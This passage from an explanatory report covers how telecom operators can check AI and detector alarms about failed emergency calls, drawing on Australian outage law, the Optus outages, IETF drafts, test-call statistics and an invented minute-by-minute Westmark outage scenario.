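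Some problems don't need most of this review. Riccobene and colleagues treat a problem as certain if a service has clearly missed an agreed performance target. That is reasonable only if the measurement is right. In Swisscom's first trial, late data made healthy services look as if they had lost traffic, so a reviewer should still confirm that the readings are complete and current.

Engineers sometimes discard an alarm about a real problem, as they did at Optus when they attributed two alarms to planned work. Because a discarded alarm gets no further review, an operator should reopen it when another sign of trouble, such as a customer's report, comes from the same equipment or area.

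Each alarm can carry two scores from 0 to 100. The confidence score measures the detector's confidence that a reading is abnormal, and the concern score shows how much the operator should worry about the service. Suppose a counter normally reads between 0 and 10. In the draft's examples, a reading of 1,000 might get a confidence score of 99, while a reading of 120 might get 10. A reading of 20 might get a concern score of 40 if the counter rarely leaves its normal range.

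The concern and confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities. The draft gives no formula for them, and a confidence of only 10 for a reading twelve times the normal maximum shows how freely developers can set the scale. An operator can find out what a score means on its own network by counting how many past alarms with that score were real. The proposed data format requires a concern score but not a confidence score, so an engineer may see that an alarm is worrying without seeing how much confidence the detector assigned to it.

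The draft is inconsistent about who validates. In one passage, an expert, an algorithm or both can carry out any stage. In another, the validators are network engineers, who may use AI for help. The record must name the validator, but the field for whether the validator was a person or a program is optional. An operator should make that field compulsory, because otherwise "confirmed" could mean only that two programs produced the same result.

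The document is a working draft with experimental status, not an adopted standard. Riccobene and colleagues will count the experiment as a success if at least one open-source version works on real networks. Their tool, Antagonist, already has a screen where people can check labels, and it is being connected to Swisscom's detector. The workflow covers only the operations centre and includes no test for deciding when to warn a dispatcher or publish a notice.

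### Keeping the data behind an alarm

A reviewer can check an alarm properly only if its data still exists. Graf and colleagues therefore want a detection system to preserve the data that led to each alarm, along with an explanation that a person can understand. They also want engineers to be able to rerun the detector on the same input. Their draft requires the system to raise an alarm when the concern score passes the threshold, but it describes keeping the evidence as "important" rather than mandatory.

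Rerunning a detector once all the data has arrived can expose a false alarm. Suppose a detector reports at 10:00 that a region has lost 40% of its traffic. Engineers rerun it at 10:30, after the last counts have reached the database, and the loss disappears. The network was healthy, but the 10:00 data was incomplete. The operator has to keep both versions of the data, because engineers can't see why the alarm went off from the complete version alone.

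The level of detail in the stored data matters as much as how long the operator keeps it. If an operator keeps only national totals, nobody can later rerun the detector on one region. In the format that Riccobene and colleagues propose, the record holds an optional pointer to the source of the data rather than a copy, so the pointer stops working if the operator deletes the data after a week.

When the output comes from a language model, the operator should save the ticket, every command and its result, the exact version of the model, and the text before and after human editing. A rerun may produce a different answer, so it cannot replace the original record. Stored data also needs protection. Graf and colleagues warn that someone who compromises this data could suppress real alarms or cause false ones.

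Engineers should replay recorded data from ordinary days, as well as from incidents, through a changed detector. A more sensitive detector will nearly always look better on the outage that prompted the change, but only data from ordinary days will show how many false alarms it adds.

### What Australian law requires

Australia has detailed rules on emergency calls, partly because of the Optus outages. The main ones are in the version of ACMA's *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. ACMA's *Rules for significant and major outages* explains a companion standard on messages to customers.

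| Duty | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carry emergency calls | Always, unless something outside the operator's control prevents it | Immediate |
| Test emergency calls, including through other operators' networks | Always | "Reasonable steps", with no set frequency |
| Inform emergency services, ACMA and other agencies | Major or significant local outage that affects emergency calls | As soon as practicable after a material change, and at least every 6 hours on the first day, then daily |
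| Update customers | Major or significant local outage | Every 6 hours on the first day, then daily |
| Check on people whose emergency calls failed | Major outage | As soon as practicable |
| Send a written report to ACMA and the government | Major outage that affects emergency calls | Within 45 days of restoration |

A major outage lasts more than 60 minutes and affects at least 100,000 services, or all of an operator's services in a state or territory. A significant local outage affects at least 250 services in remote Australia for three hours or more, or at least 1,000 services in regional Australia for six hours or more. There is no significant local outage threshold for big cities, where ACMA expects overlapping networks to keep people connected.

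The definitions also cover outages that are "likely" to affect that many services or that the operator expects to last that long. The operator decides whether such an outage has occurred, so an AI forecast can affect whether a legal duty begins. If a model predicts a 40-minute repair and the outage lasts three hours, the operator may start informing emergency services too late.

Misidentifying the cause of an outage can also have legal consequences. When a natural disaster causes an outage, operators still have to inform emergency agencies, but they can inform the public through their websites alone. If a model wrongly attributes a software fault to a storm, an operator could stop sending the text messages and emails that the law requires, and customers without internet access would not see the website.

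It is less clear how the definitions apply when only emergency calls fail. In the 2025 Optus outage, ordinary calls soon recovered but emergency calls did not. A phone that can reach every number except Triple Zero arguably still has a service, so the operator might not count it as affected. The duty to carry emergency calls applies to outages of any size, and ACMA's court case against Optus is based partly on that duty.

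Operators must also monitor around the clock the number of calls to Triple Zero, but the stated purpose is to detect floods of non-emergency calls. An operator could set an alarm for sudden rises in the national total and still miss a region where calls have stopped.

The rules require operators to pass on the "scale or suspected scale" and the "cause or likely cause", using whatever information they have at the time. Operators can withhold the cause if publishing it might endanger network or national security.

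The 45-day report must include the number of failed emergency calls that the operator "has been able to identify", so the figure is a minimum. Under the present deadline, Optus's report on the 2023 outage would have been due about a month before Optus corrected its count of failed calls.

### The Bean review and the Senate inquiry

Several of these rules came from the government's review of the 2023 Optus outage. Richard Bean, who led the review, submitted 18 recommendations in March 2024, according to Critical Comms' *Govt responds to post-incident review of Optus outage*. The recommendations included rules on what operators tell customers, a testing regime for networks and phones, and a "custodian" to oversee the whole Triple Zero service.

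The argument for a custodian was that no one had a full view of the problem. The Parliament of Australia's *Committee views and recommendations* reports that no single organisation could give emergency services and the public timely advice during the 2023 outage.

The review also led to new requirements for operators. They must now shut down any mast that loses its connection to the core network. In 2023, some of Optus's 3G masts stayed on after losing that connection. An industry code now also requires thorough tests of changes that may affect emergency calls, according to Critical Comms' *ACMA approves new rules to strengthen Triple Zero*. The testing rule helps only if someone recognises that a change may affect those calls, which Nokia did not do before the 2025 firewall work.

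In February 2026, the government ordered a review of emergency-call law, the last outstanding recommendation. iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation* reports that the existing rules were designed for fixed lines, but 85% of emergency calls now come from mobiles.

A second Senate inquiry reported in September 2026, after examining eight failures between 2018 and July 2026. Its 11 recommendations include binding reliability standards, automatic compensation, a way to contact Triple Zero by text, and a public body to take over call answering from Telstra. Information Age reports that the committee also wants a review of the "fragmented" process for checking on people whose calls failed.

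The committee also wants operators to let customers use another operator's network when their own is unavailable. The Point reports that Labor senators opposed making this compulsory and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry. The committee's recommendations create no duties until the government or parliament acts. None of the proposals in these accounts concerns AI.

### Which rules address AI

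The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only law discussed here that regulates the AI system itself. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

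The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and excludes tools used only for cybersecurity. A tool that detects failed emergency calls might qualify, but one that forecasts data demand for network planning probably would not.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to confirm which date applies.

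The other rules concern the outage and apply whether a person, a simple threshold or a language model found it.

| Rules | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, emergency-call rules | As soon as practicable, then at least every 6 hours on the first day | Within 45 days of restoration |
| EU, NIS2 directive as adopted in 2022 | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Within 72 hours, then a final report a month after that |
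| US, FCC's long-standing outage rules | Within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage | Within 72 hours, then a final report within 30 days |

In 2022 the FCC also adopted a 30-minute limit for telling 911 centres about an outage that may affect them. Operators should confirm these deadlines before building them into a procedure, because EU countries write the directive into their own laws and both the EU and the US have been revising their reporting rules.

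Most of these time limits start only when the operator learns of the outage. They would have had little effect during the first 13 hours of the 2025 Optus outage, because Optus did not yet know that emergency calls were failing.

### Checks for each use

The law leaves operators to decide how much evidence they need before they act on an AI output. The checks proposed below require more evidence when a mistake would be hard to reverse, and less when waiting could lead to a death.

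| Use | Evidence needed | Who approves | Time allowed | What to say while uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal triage | Current readings, recent changes and a check for missing data | Engineer on shift | 5 minutes for anything that may affect emergency calls | "Unusual readings, effect unknown" |
| Sending a crew | Two kinds of measurement that point to the same equipment | Shift leader | 15 minutes | "Suspected fault, test before replacing parts" |
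| Warning emergency services | One failed emergency test call | Duty manager, or the engineer if the manager does not answer within 2 minutes | 10 minutes from the alarm | "Calls from this area may be failing" |
| Public notice | Two failed test calls, or records of customers' failed calls | Duty manager | 20 minutes from the alarm | What people should do and when the next update will come |
| Regulator's report | Saved data, call records from every part of the network, and a rerun of the detector | Senior engineer who did not handle the outage | The legal deadline | "At least", "estimated" or "not yet known" |
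| Declaring service restored | Enough successful test calls from every affected area, and normal results for customers' calls | Incident leader and a second engineer who looks for remaining failures | No limit | "Service is returning, but some calls may still fail" |

Software can do most internal triage by ranking or grouping routine alarms, but an engineer should look at every alarm that may involve emergency calls, even if the model gives it a low priority.

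A crew needs evidence of where the fault is and what type it is, not just evidence that something is wrong. If a language model identifies a switch as the cause, the engineer should check the readings from that switch and from the equipment on either side. The work order should list other possible causes that would need different tools.

The regulator's report should treat the existence, extent and cause of the outage as separate claims. For each figure, it should give the data source and say which failed calls the operator could not have counted. A language model can draft the text, but the approver should trace every number to a record and check the draft against the full list of affected areas for omissions.

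A conclusion that service has been restored should get the slowest check. It takes roughly 300 successful test calls to make even a 1% failure rate unlikely. Some of the tests should check whether phones can switch to another operator's network. According to iTnews, an estimated 1.7 million Samsung phones in Australia had software that could place emergency calls only through a Vodafone 3G network that had already shut down.

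These checks do not all have the same support.

| Check | Main basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring regions separately | Evidence | Strong, from the arithmetic and the Optus outage |
| Test calls | Evidence and rules | Strong for finding a large failure, weak for ruling out a small one |
| Showing reviewers the original readings | Evidence | Moderate, from small studies outside telecoms |
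| Naming one responsible approver | Evidence | Indirect, from tests on teams of AI agents |
| Six-hourly updates, welfare checks and the 45-day report | Rules | Binding in Australia when an outage meets the definitions |
| Saving data and rerunning the detector | Judgement | Recommended in IETF drafts, which are not binding |
| The limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes | Judgement | Untested, so operators should try them in drills |
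| A second engineer who looks for remaining failures | Judgement | Plausible, but without direct evidence |

### What three test calls can show

A few test calls can provide enough evidence to act on a doubtful alarm. Suppose an operator gets 25 alarms about emergency calls and only one is real, a precision of 4%. An engineer makes three test calls for each alarm. In the real failure, 75% of calls fail, while on a healthy network 1% of test calls fail for ordinary reasons, such as a weak signal.

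In the real case, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the three calls fails, as there would have been at Optus. On a healthy network the chance is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

Across the 24 false alarms, about 0.7 would therefore produce a failed test call. Among alarms with at least one failed call, the share that are real is

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.71) ≈ 58%

Three calls have raised the precision from 4% to 58%. That is enough to warn a dispatcher, who can use an uncertain message and discard it later.

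If the operator waits for two of the three calls to fail, about 99% of the remaining alarms are real, but the test misses about 16% of real failures of this size. This stricter test suits a public notice better, since false warnings can weaken the public's response to later ones. When only one call fails, the engineer should warn the emergency services and keep testing, so that a public notice can follow if more calls fail.

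The calculation is valid only if the test calls fail independently and go through the suspect equipment. Three calls from one phone beside a working mast add little evidence. Even well-placed calls cannot rule out a small partial failure, so three successful calls are not enough reason to close the alarm while other warning signs remain.

### One alarm, minute by minute

In this invented example, engineers start planned work at 2:00 on a gateway that serves the Westmark region. The operator monitors emergency calls by region and keeps test phones in Westmark.

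| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:12 | A detector flags a rise in failed phone registrations in Westmark. A language model adds: "Expected effect of planned work. No customer impact." |
| 2:13 | The engineer on shift reads the work plan. It predicts a disturbance of up to 5 minutes, and this one has lasted 12. The system saves the data behind the alarm. |
| 2:15 | Three test phones in Westmark make emergency test calls. Two fail. |
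| 2:16 | The engineer checks the regional data. No emergency calls from Westmark have connected since 2:00, but the national total looks normal. Records from local masts show two failed attempts by customers. |
| 2:17 | The duty manager approves a warning to the emergency services and tells the gateway team to reverse the work. |
| 2:22 | The operator publishes a notice on its website and social media and sends it to local radio. |
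| 2:24 | The gateway is back in service. |
| 2:26 | Ten test calls all connect. The notice stays up. |
| 2:40 | Staff finish searching the call records. Five emergency calls from four phones failed. One caller later got through, and the operator asks the police to check on the other three. |
| 3:30 | About 300 test calls have connected, along with every emergency call that customers have made since 2:24. The incident leader and a second engineer declare the service restored. |

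The model's explanation at 2:12 was half right, because the planned work had caused the disturbance, but its second sentence was wrong and had no evidence behind it. The engineer could disprove that sentence without finding the full cause. Comparing the alarm with the plan took a minute, and the test calls took two more.

The regional count was weak evidence on its own. If Westmark normally has eight emergency calls an hour at that time of night, about two would be due in 15 minutes. The chance of seeing none on a healthy network is

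e⁻² ≈ 14%

A quiet night could easily explain the lack of completed calls. The failed attempts the masts recorded were better evidence of an outage, because they showed that people had tried to call. A lack of completed calls at midday, when many more are expected, could be convincing by itself.

The warning sent at 2:17 reads:

> Some emergency calls from our mobile customers in Westmark may not be connecting. Two of three test calls failed at 2:15. We do not yet know how many callers are affected. We are reversing planned work that may be the cause. We will update you by 2:35.

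The public notice is shorter:

> Some calls to 000 from our mobile network in Westmark are failing. If your call fails, use a landline or a phone on another network. If you cannot find one, go to the nearest place where someone can help. The next update is at 2:50.

The last piece of advice matters in rural areas. Farmers told the Senate inquiry that many rural places have only one mobile provider (Crosby, 2026, *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul*), so telling people there to borrow a phone on another network would waste their time.

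The outage lasted 24 minutes, too short to count as a major outage in Australia. The legal duties to send regular updates, check on callers and write a report within 45 days would probably not apply, even though five emergency calls failed. Checking on callers is still worthwhile. After Optus's 76-minute outage in September 2026, police in Victoria completed about 40 checks and found no adverse outcomes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia*.

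The next day, engineers mark the problem as confirmed and analyse the alarm. When they rerun the detector on the saved data with a lower threshold, the alarm goes off at 2:05 instead of 2:12. But on data from the previous 30 days, the lower threshold adds 40 false alarms a day. They keep the old threshold and schedule automatic test calls for the start of any gateway work, because such calls could have exposed the failure within a minute or two.

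### When to warn before confirming

Review takes time, and in an emergency a delay can do more harm than a false warning. If every emergency call from a region fails during a busy period with 40 calls an hour, about ten more calls will fail during a 15-minute investigation. That is a good reason not to require a full diagnosis before a warning. A three-minute test is easier to justify, because only about two calls would fail in that time and the test would prevent most false warnings.

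If the operator has no phone available for that short test, or gets no clear result within ten minutes, it should warn the emergency services anyway and tell them the problem is unconfirmed. The cost-loss rule supports this because a dispatcher loses little by reading a warning that proves false. The Australian duty to share an outage's suspected scale and cause also supports it.

| Send now and confirm later | Confirm first |
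|---|---|
| Emergency calls may be failing in an area | Emergency calls are working again |
| People should try another phone if a call fails | People should stop using a backup number or temporary service |
| The number of affected customers is unknown | An exact number of affected customers |
| Engineers are investigating recent work | The recent work caused the outage |
| The next update will come at a stated time | Service will return at a stated time |

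Statements in the left-hand column do little harm if they are wrong, and people can act on them without knowing the cause. Statements in the right-hand column can lead people to drop a precaution, and false ones can be repeated as fact in later reports.

Operators can save more time by preparing than by skipping the review. They can agree on the wording with the emergency services in advance, leaving blanks for the area, the evidence and the time of the next update. They can also assign a named duty manager to every night shift and let the engineer send the first warning alone if that person does not answer. A language model can fill in the blanks within seconds. Because a warning sent to the wrong town would leave the affected town without one, the engineer should compare the area in the message with the alarm before sending it.

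The operator should also follow up on a first warning. If later tests show that calls were connecting all along, it should tell everyone who received the warning and explain what prompted it. If the test results are still unclear when the promised update is due, the operator should still send the update and say what it has checked so far.
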